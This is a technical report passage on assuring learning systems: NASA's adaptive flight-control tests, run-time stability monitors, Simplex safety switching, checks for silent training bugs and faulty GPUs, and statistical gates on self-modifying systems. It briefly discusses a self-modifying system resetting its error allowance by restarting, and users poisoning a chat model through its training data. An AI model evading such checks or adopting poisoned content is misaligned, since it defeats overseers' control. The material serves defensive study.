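Adaptation gave no consistent improvement, and it made the aircraft much harder for Pilot B to control in roll. The two ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections are out of phase with the aircraft's motion and keep it oscillating. The comparison is rough because the pilots were also learning. Pilot A's rating without adaptation improved from 5 to 3 when the pilot flew the same failure again.

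Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to particular weights. One weight fed roll commands into the pitch correction, which reduced the unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. Changing another weight from −0.15 to −0.5 would have restored the roll response in their model of the aircraft. The network never made this change because the errors during the roll oscillation fell within its dead zones, the ranges of error it was set to ignore. The engineers had set these dead zones at 120% of the errors in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft, to prevent needless learning.

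The results were better for the canard failures. With a moderate failure, Pilot A found that adaptation removed the tendency to oscillate in formation flight. Pilot B found precise positioning easier but larger corrections slightly harder. For more severe failures, Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how close the aircraft was to instability. In the worst case flown both with and without adaptation, adaptation increased how much the tail's response could weaken before the aircraft became unstable, from about 18% to about 44%.

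But the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, and one weight reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, while its safety margin at high frequencies shrank. The learning rule could not prevent this because it reduced the tracking error without any measurement of the safety margin.

Burken and colleagues found a related fault in the choice of inputs. One input was the output of the conventional feedback controller, which was computed from the same error as the learning signal. This input and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so the input's weight tended to grow in one direction. A delay of about 0.05 seconds between the network and the flight computer made the errors last longer, and the weight grew further. Eventually the aircraft could oscillate even after the pilot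 had stopped moving the stick.

Gen 2a removed that input and used a single, smaller dead zone for each axis. It also shrank the weights a little at every step and slowed learning when the inputs were large:

$$\hat{G} = \frac{G}{1 + B^\top R\, B}$$

The designer chooses the constants in $R$. If $B^\top R B$ is 3, learning slows to a quarter of its normal speed. With the stabilator locked, the largest roll-rate error in a series of turns was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, about the same or worse with Gen 2, and 7 with Gen 2a. The average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without adaptation, 5 with Gen 2 and 3 with Gen 2a. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data.

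Bomben and colleagues report that the floating limiter disengaged the system a few times during aggressive flying, but they do not give a number. They report no nuisance trips in normal flying and describe the test disengagements as benign. The evidence that the limiter can contain a runaway network comes from the simulated hardovers.

### Monitoring the learning itself

The floating limiter judges only the network's output. A monitor can also check whether the learning is settling down, using a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose decrease shows that a system is returning towards a safe resting state. If we measure the state $x$ so that the resting state is 0, the function $V$ must satisfy

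$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ for } x \ne 0, \qquad V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) \le 0.$$

The last condition makes "$V$ is at most $c$" an inductive invariant for any number $c$, because if $V$ never rises, it cannot go from at most $c$ to above $c$. For the one-weight learner from the start of this report, with target 3 and learning rate 0.1, we can use $V = (w-3)^2$. Each step multiplies $V$ by 0.64, so the weight approaches 3.

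NASA's papers cite a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. The proof does not rule out the oscillation that Pilot B experienced, because an oscillation of constant size is bounded. A useful guarantee would need a bound small enough for the pilot to fly comfortably and a model of how the pilot reacts.

Yerramalla, Cukic, Fuller and their colleagues at West Virginia University used the same idea as a run-time check. Their monitor computes Lyapunov-like functions from the current state of the Gen 1 network and checks for signs that the learning is moving away from a stable state. It can run in flight conditions that no stability proof covers.

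*Stability Monitoring and Analysis of Learning in Adaptive Systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) calls stability a heuristic measure of reliability. The one-weight learner shows why it is only a heuristic. If the target changes to 10 when the weight is 3, the next step moves the weight to 4.4, and $(w-3)^2$ rises from 0 to 1.96. The monitor would raise an alarm even though the learner is correctly following the new target. It would also raise no alarm for a network that settles smoothly on wrong values.

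*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* also argues for continual monitoring, and covers both the incoming data and the network's internal structure. Liu and colleagues monitor the data with a program that draws a boundary around data from normal flight and measures how far new data falls outside it. After learning from 40 seconds of simulated normal flight, the program detected both a stuck stabilator and the loss of half an aileron. The data from the damaged aileron fell further outside the boundary than the data from the stuck stabilator.

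Two simulated failures are limited evidence. Using such a detector to block unusual data from the network is also difficult, because damage produces unusual data that the network needs to learn from. The detector would have to distinguish a damaged aircraft from a broken sensor, and distance from normal data is not enough to do this.

Schumann and Gupta, at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed measuring confidence in the network's output. In a Bayesian approach, the data leaves some uncertainty about each weight, so the output has an error bar. For example, if a network outputs $wx$ and the data shows that $w$ is 2 ± 0.1, the output is 2 ± 0.1 when $x = 1$, but 20 ± 1 when $x = 10$. A controller could ignore the network's correction when the error bar is too wide. The error bar is reliable only if the network's form suits the problem, and an output with a narrow error bar can still be unsafe.

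Gen 2a used a simpler quantity that its designers also called neural network confidence. This quantity combined the network's correction with the learning signal, and the controller learned more slowly when confidence was low.

### A baseline controller that can always recover

When the NF-15B's monitors disengaged the network, the conventional control laws had to recover the aircraft. The engineers tested this by inserting a hardover every half-second during simulated manoeuvres, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 tests. A proof would also have to cover manoeuvres that nobody simulated and the moments between tests.

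The Simplex architecture is designed to allow such a proof. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as a simple safe controller, a high-performance controller that need not be trusted, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it ran.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapts this design for a neural controller that continues to learn. In the traditional version, the safe controller, usually called the baseline, stays in control permanently once the monitor has switched to it. The neural version can return control to the network, which it retrains during operation to make fewer unsafe proposals.

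The switching test has to switch to the baseline while the baseline can still recover. For example, a rover approaching a wall can raise or lower its speed by 1 at each step, or keep it the same, and it then moves as many metres as its new speed. The baseline always brakes. From speed 4 the rover will move another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres before stopping, and from speed $v$ it will move another $v(v-1)/2$ metres. A state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away.

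Suppose the network always proposes keeping the current speed:

| Distance left | Speed | Distance left if accepted | Distance then needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Accept |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | Brake to 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Brake to 2 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | Brake to 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Brake to 0 |

The rover stops just as it reaches the wall. If the test had checked only for a collision at the next step, it would have accepted the second proposal because 2 metres would remain, but braking to speed 3 would then be too late to prevent a collision.

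The general proof needs three ingredients. Let $f(x, u)$ be the state that follows when a controller takes action $u$ in state $x$. Let $b(x)$ be the baseline's action, and let $R$ be the set of recoverable states. Every state in $R$ must be safe, and the baseline must keep the system in $R$:

$$x \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, b(x)) \in R$$

The monitor accepts the network's action $u$ only if $f(x, u)$ is in $R$, and otherwise uses $b(x)$. If the current state $x$ is in $R$, the next state is too, either because the monitor checked the network's action or because of the baseline's property. A system that starts in $R$ therefore stays there, and every state it reaches is safe.

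The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it holds even if the network is badly trained, changes between steps, or produces random numbers. This avoids the difficulty of certifying a region of weight space, because the monitor checks only one action at a time. The monitor and the baseline must still run on time, however long retraining takes, and the network must have no way to alter them.

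The same argument shows that control can safely return to the network whenever the network's next proposed action leads to a recoverable state. This rule alone could make the system switch back and forth rapidly. To reduce the switching, a designer might also require that a simulation of the network over the next ten steps triggers no override, though the safety proof does not need this.

Retraining matters because if the network always proposed driving at the wall, the baseline would keep the rover safe but the rover would never reach its destination. Phan and colleagues tested their design on a rover that seeks a target in a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas, a device that controls a patient's insulin. They report that retraining can make the network safer without greatly reducing its performance.

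The artificial pancreas shows why the recoverable region can be much smaller than the safe region. A device that delivers only insulin cannot remove it from the body, so a patient's blood sugar may be normal now but already certain to fall too low. The monitor has to predict this from a model of the patient, just as the rover's monitor uses a formula for the stopping distance.

### When the physical model is wrong

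The proof is valid, but it assumes that the rover's brakes are dry. Suppose they are wet, so the first attempt to brake has no effect. The monitor doesn't account for this and accepts the first proposal in the table, which leaves the rover 6 metres from the wall at speed 4. The baseline then tries to brake, but the rover moves another 4 metres. On the next step it slows to speed 3 and hits the wall, which is only 2 metres away.

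Such errors are common even with careful modelling. Bomben and colleagues found that the canard failures were, fortunately, less severe in flight than in the simulator. They also report that the simplified model inside the conventional controller contributed to the unwanted mixing of pitch and roll after a tail surface locked. The usual aerospace standards for such models did not cover this mixing.

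Fulton and Platzer proposed a reply in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their learning system keeps several models of the world, discards any that observations contradict, and allows only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. The rover would start with both the dry and the wet model. With 10 metres left at speed 4, under the wet model the rover needs 4 + 6 = 10 metres to stop, so it must brake immediately. If it slows at the first attempt, the system can discard the wet model and use the shorter stopping distance.

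New models come from verification-preserving model updates. A formula $\varphi$ describes a model and its safety property, and a tactic $e$, a small program that constructs a proof, proves $\varphi$. An update turns this pair into a new one:

$$(\varphi, e) \;\mapsto\; (\psi, f), \quad \text{where } f \text{ proves } \psi$$

The changed model therefore always comes with its own proof, much as a new checker in Milawa comes with a proof of the fidelity claim. Taken literally, the definition requires only that $\psi$ have a proof, so a trivial formula would satisfy it. The designer must make sure that $\psi$ still states the safety property that matters.

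This approach replaces the assumption that one model is right with the weaker assumption that at least one of the remaining models is. It still fails if the brakes are wet and oily and no model includes oil. It also fails if the system discards the wet model on a dry morning, it rains in the afternoon, and the system can't bring the model back. Keeping more models makes the system safer but more cautious, because an action must be safe in all of them.

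The recoverable region is harder to find for machines with more variables. With 100 possible values for each variable, the rover has 10,000 combinations of distance and speed, while a machine with ten variables has $10^{20}$ combinations. Designers can use equations instead of listing states, but they have to find equations that suit the machine. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* gives implementation details for two autonomous systems with learned components, but designers have to work out a new switching rule for each machine.

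## Invariants checked during neural network training

In 2022, a software error went unnoticed for ten days during the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the run took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs.

The model was too large for one GPU, so the developers used tensor parallelism, which splits most layers into pieces and puts each piece on a different GPU. Normalisation layers are small, so every GPU in the group kept a full copy of them. As long as every GPU applies the same update, copies that start equal stay equal, so "the copies are equal" is an inductive invariant.

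The copies of the weights diverged because of a bug in the optimiser, the code that applies the updates. To avoid very large steps, the optimiser clips the gradient, scaling it down if it exceeds a limit. For the copied layers, it clipped the gradient only on the first GPU. Suppose two copies of a weight are both 1, the gradient is 3, clipping reduces it to 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. The copy on the first GPU moves to 0.99 and the other moves to 0.97.

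The program didn't crash, and the loss looked normal. The damage appeared only when someone merged the pieces into a single file, for example to use the finished model, because the file holds only one copy of each layer. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model in *Training with Confidence* (2025). Merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

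BLOOM's developers found the error by luck while investigating a different one. Jiang and colleagues report in their case study that merging the weights and limiting the damage took 9 more days, but in their introduction they give 12 days for diagnosis and repair. They do not explain the difference, though the longer figure may include a few days of diagnosis. Detection and repair together took 19 to 22 days.

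### Inferring rules from programs that work

Comparing the copies after every step would have caught the error almost immediately, but someone has to think of that comparison before the error occurs. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to find such rules automatically. It works in five stages:

1. It runs training programs that are believed to be correct, such as a library's official examples, and records function calls and changes to the model and optimiser. For each array of numbers it stores a hash, a short code computed from the contents, so equal arrays have equal hashes.
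2. It fills in general templates with whatever appears in the recordings, which gives a long list of possible rules.
3. For each possible rule, it collects the cases where the rule held and the cases where it failed.
4. It looks for a precondition that is true in all the first cases and false in all the second. If it cannot find one, it discards the rule.
5. It checks the remaining rules in a different program while that program trains, and reports any violation.

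There are five templates, and developers can add more:

| Template | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Two values are equal | Copies of a normalisation layer match |
| One event happens during another | The optimiser's step changes the weights |
| Certain calls happen together, in order | The program clears old gradients before computing new ones |
| An argument is the same, or different, in every call | Each process that loads data gets its own random seed |
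| A function's output has a certain property | The output is in the intended number format |

TrainCheck inferred the BLOOM rule from a small training run on two GPUs. Its first candidate was that any two arrays of weights are equal. This is usually false because most layers are split between the GPUs, and the recording of the run contained 38 unequal pairs for every equal pair.

In a simplified version of the recording, one pair of arrays is equal and two pairs are not. The equal pair has three features: neither array is part of a split layer, both are stored on a GPU, and they are on different GPUs. TrainCheck drops the second feature because it is also true of the unequal pairs. The other two together are false for both unequal pairs, so they become the precondition. If $p$ and $q$ are the weights of the same layer at the same training step, and "rank" is a GPU's position in the tensor-parallel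 group, the rule is:

$$\neg\,\text{split}(p) \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{split}(q) \,\wedge\, \text{rank}(p) \ne \text{rank}(q) \;\Rightarrow\; p = q$$

A rule can also hold in several unrelated situations. BLOOM also used data parallelism, in which groups of GPUs hold the same weights, process different data and combine their gradients. Weights must match between these groups, whether or not the layer is split. When no single precondition works, TrainCheck divides the cases where the rule holds into sets, finds a precondition for each set, and joins the preconditions with "or".

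When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM error, gradient clipping first took effect in the second step, and TrainCheck reported a violation in the third. The weights matched between data-parallel groups but differed within a tensor-parallel group. Only the normalisation layers were not split, so the mismatch pointed directly to how the optimiser handled those layers.

Daikon, a tool from 1999, also infers invariants from recorded runs, but it looks for relations such as "the index is less than the length of the list" between ordinary program variables. Jiang and colleagues explain that such relations are too low-level to express most training errors. They also say that invariant-mining tools typically evaluate a possible rule by how often it holds, so such a tool could easily discard a rule that fails 38 times out of 39.

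Earlier tools mostly infer rules for the program they recorded, while TrainCheck's rules concern library functions and objects that many programs share. For BLOOM, the example program used a different optimiser from the faulty program, so rules about function calls in the example's optimiser did not carry over. The rule about equal copies did.

### How well the inferred rules worked

Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent errors, which produce no error message, to find out what such rules should catch. About a third came from the user's code and another third from the training framework. The rest came from mathematical operations, hardware, compilers and other sources. These shares may not be typical, because the researchers chose errors with a clear description and a known cause, and the hardest errors to diagnose rarely have either.

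They then reproduced 20 errors, 6 of them from this collection, and compared TrainCheck with several other detectors. TrainCheck found 18, all within one training step of the fault taking effect. Three detectors that watch the loss, accuracy and gradient size together found only 2, and in both the model had completely stopped learning. PyTea and NeuRI, which check mainly that arrays have the right shapes, found 1.

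TrainCheck does not track plain numbers in Python, so it missed an error in which the program miscalculated the number of steps and ended training too early. It also missed an error that left some weights out of a saved file, because that error affected only a local variable in the saving function.

The result is impressive, but the test somewhat favoured TrainCheck, because its templates came from studying errors of this kind and the researchers inferred the rules from examples that suited each error's library. In a further test on the 18 detected errors, they chose the examples at random from the library's tutorials. With five tutorials, TrainCheck detected 76% of the errors on average. With two similar programs it detected 82%, and with two runs of the same program under other settings it detected 91%. A rule about a rarely used feature is easy to miss. For one of the errors, only 1 of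 the 15 available tutorials for the DeepSpeed library covered the relevant feature.

TrainCheck also helped diagnose six open problems that users had reported. In one, a model stopped learning when its user moved the training to several GPUs. The library had replaced the model's weights with new ones, but the optimiser was still updating the old ones. The rule "a step changes the weights" failed, which pointed to the cause. According to the paper's introduction, the libraries' developers have confirmed all six problems and fixed three, but a later section mentions only three as confirmed and fixed.

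### Rules that hold by accident

A rule can hold in every example program without being necessary for correctness. Dropout, for instance, is a training technique that randomly switches off a fraction of units, and the designer chooses the fraction. If every example program uses 0.5, "the dropout rate is 0.5" looks like an invariant. TrainCheck raised 100 violations for the model that had stopped learning, and 48 were irrelevant. Some of these were about constants like the dropout rate, and 26 were raised because the program never called ReLU, which that model does not use.

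Preconditions remove many accidental rules. TrainCheck finds them by comparing cases where a relation holds with cases where it fails, so it can't find one for a relation that never fails in the recordings. Its rules without preconditions transfer less well to other programs. More varied examples also help, because a single program with a dropout rate of 0.3 would rule out the accidental rule above.

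TrainCheck can also discard a rule that is needed. If the two-GPU example had contained the clipping bug, TrainCheck would have recorded the unequal copies as failures of the rule that copies must be equal, and probably discarded that rule. The method therefore depends on correct examples, but their developers can't be sure an example is correct if its errors are silent.

Jiang and colleagues measured false alarms on 63 programs without known bugs. The rate was below 2% when they inferred rules from five or six programs, and below 5% with two or three. But six programs can yield about 3,000 rules, and if 2% of them failed on a sound program, the developer would have 60 false reports to read. The researchers suggest keeping only about 100 rules, which would reduce the false reports to two.

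Checking 100 rules with TrainCheck usually slowed training by less than 2%, though one tiny model took 1.6 times as long to train. The slowdown is small partly because TrainCheck compares hashes instead of whole arrays. But comparing hashes shows only whether two arrays are equal, not how far apart they are, so TrainCheck can't check approximate invariants such as the conservation laws of gradient training. It also interferes with PyTorch's compiler, which many developers use to speed up training, and doesn't track what happens inside code written in languages other than Python.

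### Rules written by hand

Experts who write the rules themselves don't need sound examples. Ben Braiek and Khomh did this in TheDeepChecker, a library for TensorFlow programs. They listed common training mistakes, worked out which property each violates, and wrote checks to run before, during and after training. For example, an untrained classifier should do no better or worse than guessing. With ten classes, it should give each a probability of about 0.1, so its loss should start near $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. A much higher initial loss suggests badly chosen initial weights.

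They tested the library on programs with deliberately inserted faults and on 20 real faulty programs. They report that it covered more kinds of bug and detected unstable learning more accurately than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applies its rules to training logs.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) evaluates a newer set of 18 hand-written checks for PyTorch. They need only a model and one batch of data, so a developer can use them before writing a full training program. One check replaces the first item in a batch with a copy of the second, then confirms that the outputs for the other items have not changed. This metamorphic test exposed a real bug in GCViT, an image model in the widely used timm library. The model's prediction for one image depended on which other images were in the batch.

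Gwardys inserted 17 kinds of bug into 191 models that had not been used to develop the tool. The tool detected 78% of the bugs, compared with 48% for a monitor that watched a short training run and 40% for an older library of checks. It also reported a failure for 11 of the 191 unmodified models. Gwardys chose the bugs and designed checks for each, so these figures probably overstate how well the tool detects bugs in general. Only 3 of the 18 errors that TrainCheck's developers have published were of a kind that a test before training could find.

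Hand-written rules can be wrong too. The rule "every trainable weight changes after one step" fails for models whose designers deliberately start a layer at zero, because the weights behind that layer receive no gradient in the first step. The older library, which includes this rule, failed 18% of the unmodified models in Gwardys's first collection. An early version of torchtest2 passed all its own tests but reported failures on 21 of 103 real models. Seven corrections reduced this to 4. An expert's rule is at least easy to question, because the expert can explain why it should hold.

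### Comparing a training run with a simpler one

Splitting a model across many GPUs complicates the training program. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) checks such a program against one that trains a small version of the model on a single GPU, which is much simpler and less likely to contain mistakes. The tool gives both programs the same initial weights and data, runs one training step in each, and compares the inputs, outputs and gradients of every part of the network.

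The two results are never exactly equal, because the programs add numbers in a different order and round differently. The tool measures the difference between a reference array $A$ and the corresponding array $B$ as

$$\frac{\lVert A - B \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}.$$

TTrace decides how much difference is acceptable by running the reference twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as a rounding error. If these changes alter one layer's output by 1% and another's by 0.1%, the second layer should get a stricter limit. A single limit for the whole network would either raise false alarms in the first layer or miss errors in the second.

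One error usually affects everything after it, so a developer may see differences in almost every layer. TTrace can therefore repeat the comparison, giving each part the same input in both programs. Only the faulty part then gives a different output.

TTrace detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework. In one case, a wrong calculation in the first layer took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to change the loss by 3%. TTrace needs only a single step, but relying on one step is also its main weakness. In the reproduction of the BLOOM error, clipping did not take effect until the second step, so comparing only the first would probably have missed the error. A test before the real run also can't detect a fault that a GPU develops a month later.

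### Faulty hardware

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor returns a wrong result without any warning. Two teams, both mostly at ByteDance, described how they deal with it at a conference in July 2026. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, check the arithmetic while training continues, using a system called AEGIS. One of its checks is based on an old identity for matrix multiplication. If $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

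$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1}).$$

Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$ adds up each row. For example:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of $AB$ add up to 41 and 93. The rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying $A$ by the vector $(11, 15)$ also gives 41 and 93. If a fault turns the 22 in $AB$ into 86, the first row adds up to 105 and the check fails. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full product takes a billion multiplications and the check only a million, plus some additions.

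Modern training uses 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and their rounding errors can look like faults. AEGIS reduces this problem by using the higher precision in which GPUs add up products internally. It treats a mismatch only as a possible fault, then repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the two results bit by bit. Training already computes some results twice to save memory, and AEGIS compares those with almost no extra overhead.

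AEGIS slowed training by 0.86% and found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Other methods found only one further incident in that time. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how many incidents all the methods missed.

Testing GPUs in advance is less reliable because the faults are intermittent and depend on the data. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. They estimate that the manufacturer's diagnostic test finds about 70% of faulty GPUs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthetic tests miss more than 60%, so the two teams may have meant different tests. It also reports that 40% of faults appeared around a year after installation.

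SDCHunter starts once engineers notice something suspicious, such as a jump in the loss. It divides the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data, and fixes the random numbers and the order of every calculation. The results should then be identical to the last bit, so any difference means there is a hardware fault. SDCHunter narrows the search to a small group of GPUs, lets training resume on the others, and finds the faulty device afterwards. It has dealt with 40 incidents.

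Hardware checks and software checks each catch errors that the other can miss. In the BLOOM error, every GPU correctly carried out the instructions it received, so the matrix checks would have passed. Now suppose four data-parallel GPUs each compute a gradient of 1, but a hardware fault changes one gradient to 101. The GPUs average their gradients and all apply 26. Every copy of the weights is now wrong, but the copies are still equal, so TrainCheck's rule holds.

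Rollback discards much less work when a fault is detected early. AEGIS reports a confirmed fault so that engineers can replace the GPU and restart from the last saved state, which usually loses little work. BLOOM's fault went undetected for ten days, so its developers would have had to discard a large part of the run to get back to weights that matched. They repaired the weights instead.

### Correct updates and acceptable behaviour

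All of these methods check whether the program computed the update its developers intended. TrainCheck is not meant to detect poor choices of learning rate, because a program can carry out a poor choice correctly. Suppose a chat model keeps training on its users' messages, and some users repeatedly tell it that a fake bank's web address is the real one. The copies of the weights agree, the matrix checks pass, and a reference program on one GPU learns the same thing. The model then sends other users to the fake bank. To catch this, someone has to decide which answers are acceptable and test the updated model's answers before users see them.

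## Statistical tests before a self-modification is adopted

If each update has an independent 1% chance of adopting a bad change, the chance of adopting at least one over 100 updates is about 63%. A designer could hold that total risk to 5% by allowing each update a 0.05% chance of error. But a system that keeps modifying itself has no fixed number of updates, and any constant risk per update eventually adds up to near certainty.

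*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original Gödel machine's requirement for a proof that a rewrite is worthwhile with a requirement for statistical evidence that a candidate scores higher than the current version. The designer chooses a limit, such as 5%, on the chance of ever adopting a candidate that does not score higher. Each test is stricter than the last, to keep the overall chance within that limit.

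### Dividing the error allowance

With a limit of 5%, attempt $k$ can have the allowance

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

The allowance for the $k$-th attempt is the highest chance the test may have of accepting a candidate that is no better than the current version. It equals $\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$, which is 0.025 for the first attempt, 0.0083 for the second and 0.00045 for the tenth. Because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, the first $K$ allowances add up to $0.05\left(1 - \frac{1}{K+1}\right)$, which approaches 0.05 but never exceeds it.

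Let $H_k$ be the event that candidate $k$ is no better than the current version, and $A_k$ the event that the system accepts it. A false acceptance is both at once. Whatever happened in earlier attempts, the test accepts such a candidate with probability at most $\alpha_k$, so the chance of a false acceptance at attempt $k$ is at most $\alpha_k$. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their chances, so

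$$P\Big(\bigcup_{k} (H_k \cap A_k)\Big) \;\le\; \sum_k P(H_k \cap A_k) \;\le\; \sum_k \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)} \;=\; 0.05.$$

The proof does not assume that the attempts are independent. They won't be, because each candidate builds on the versions accepted before it.

If the score measures the same thing throughout, there is at least a 95% probability that the current version's true score never falls during the system's life. This is an approximate invariant, and it does not guarantee any improvement. In the terms that Moser and colleagues use, the gate is very probably sound but is not designed to be complete.

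Failed attempts use up their allowances too. If the system could reset the count by restarting itself, it would get a new allowance of 0.025 each time. The record of attempts therefore belongs in the protected checker, along with the scoring program and the test data.

### Collecting the evidence

Wu and colleagues give the current version and the candidate the same randomly chosen questions. For each question, the test records $+1$ if only the candidate is right, $-1$ if only the current version is right, and 0 if they do equally well. Suppose the current version answers 70% of all questions correctly, only the candidate is right on 3%, and only the current version is right on 1%. If each version answered its own random sample, the difference between their scores would have about ten times the variance, so the comparison would need about ten times as many questions.

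The test must also use new questions, meaning ones that played no part in choosing the candidate. Suppose a system tries 20 candidates that are all as good as the current version, but each gets a different result from the current version on a fifth of the questions. After 100 questions, the luckiest candidate will typically score about 8 percentage points higher than the current version. The system can use these scores to choose a candidate, but it must then freeze that candidate and test it on new questions.

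Looking at the results too often causes a similar problem. If someone checks an ordinary 5% test after every question and stops as soon as it passes, a candidate with no effect will eventually pass. Wu and colleagues use a test that allows repeated checks, which works like a series of bets. The tester starts with 1 unit of money and bets a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate at every question, so that after $n$ questions the tester has

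$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i),$$

where $X_i$ is the result for question $i$. If the candidate is no better, no bet is favourable, and a result called Ville's inequality gives at most a 1-in-40 chance of ever reaching 40 units. The first attempt has an allowance of 1/40, so the system accepts the candidate if the money reaches 40, however often it checks. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this takes ten wins without a loss. The tenth attempt must reach 2,200, which takes 19 wins.

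The best fraction to bet depends on how much better the candidate is, which nobody knows in advance. The tester can therefore split the money into several parts before starting and bet a different fraction of each.

### How much evidence is needed

A test with a fixed number of questions is easier to plan. For a true gain of $\mu$, Wu and colleagues show that the following number of pairs is enough to accept the candidate with probability at least $1-\beta$:

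$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

For an 80% chance of acceptance, $\beta$ is 0.2, which gives these numbers:

| Attempt | Allowance | Pairs for a gain of 0.02 | Pairs for a gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 51,000 | 203,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 82,000 | 327,000 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 113,000 | 454,000 |

Later attempts need only slightly more pairs, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the attempt number. Small gains take many more pairs to detect. A system that has already made the easy improvements will mostly find small ones, so the amount of testing tends to rise for that reason too.

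The number the formula gives is sufficient but often far larger than necessary, because the formula ignores how rarely the two versions differ. In the example where the candidate gains 3% of questions and loses 1%, an exact test that counts only the questions where the versions differ needs roughly 800 pairs at the first attempt and 1,700 at the tenth.

A system that can't collect more evidence for later attempts will eventually stop changing. Suppose every test is limited to 20 questions and each question produces a winner. A candidate that is no better than the current version could win all 20 with probability about one in a million. From attempt 229 onwards, the allowance is smaller than that, so even 20 wins are not enough. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if the evidence from each attempt is bounded in a suitable sense, the system almost surely accepts only finitely many changes.

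### Experiments with integrals and images

Their main numerical experiment uses a program that estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into intervals. The program can change the number of intervals, and its score is the percentage of areas it gets right to within a tolerance. Since the researchers could compute every setting's true score, they knew which changes were mistakes. They ran 2,000 simulated lifetimes of 40 rounds for each tolerance:

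| Tolerance | Rule for accepting a change | Lifetimes with a false acceptance | Final score | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Quick screen of 8 pairs | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Screen, then a test at 0.05 every time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Screen, then a test with shrinking allowances | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Quick screen of 8 pairs | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
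| 0.0001 | Screen, then a test at 0.05 every time | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Screen, then a test with shrinking allowances | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.33% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, testing clearly prevented mistakes but took about nine times as much work as screening. At the stricter tolerance, it took more work and had no benefit, probably because a worse setting never beat a better one on any curve. The shrinking allowances did no better than a constant 0.05 in either case, but a constant allowance doesn't limit the total chance of error over the program's lifetime. With 40 independent candidates that had no effect, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 87%.

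That guarantee can make a system miss real improvements. In a simulation with invented gains, shrinking allowances reduced the share of lifetimes with a false acceptance from 3.95% to 0.15% when the largest available gain was 0.10. But the system accepted 0.32 real improvements per lifetime instead of 1.30, and finished with about a quarter of the total gain. Nearly all the false acceptances it avoided were changes with no effect. Under the constant allowance, at most one lifetime in 2,000 included a harmful change.

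The problem was partly that the test's betting fraction was too large for such small gains. At the tenth attempt, the test had a 4.6% chance of accepting a candidate with a gain of 0.10. But even the best possible test would have had only a 14.6% chance with the 512 observations allowed.

Wu and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on a real network, an image classifier for the 100 categories of ImageNet-100. After an initial 90 passes through the training data, they trained three copies for another 20 passes at different learning rates, chose the best on development data, and tested it on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. They then repeated this from whichever version was current:

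| Attempt | Allowance | Only the candidate right | Only the current version right | Measured gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 3,941 | 954 | 11.95 points | Accept |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 401 | 405 | −0.02 points | Reject |

On a further set of images, the accepted network scored 77.35%, compared with 65.36% before the change. The rejected candidate scored 77.39%, so there is no sign that it was harmful.

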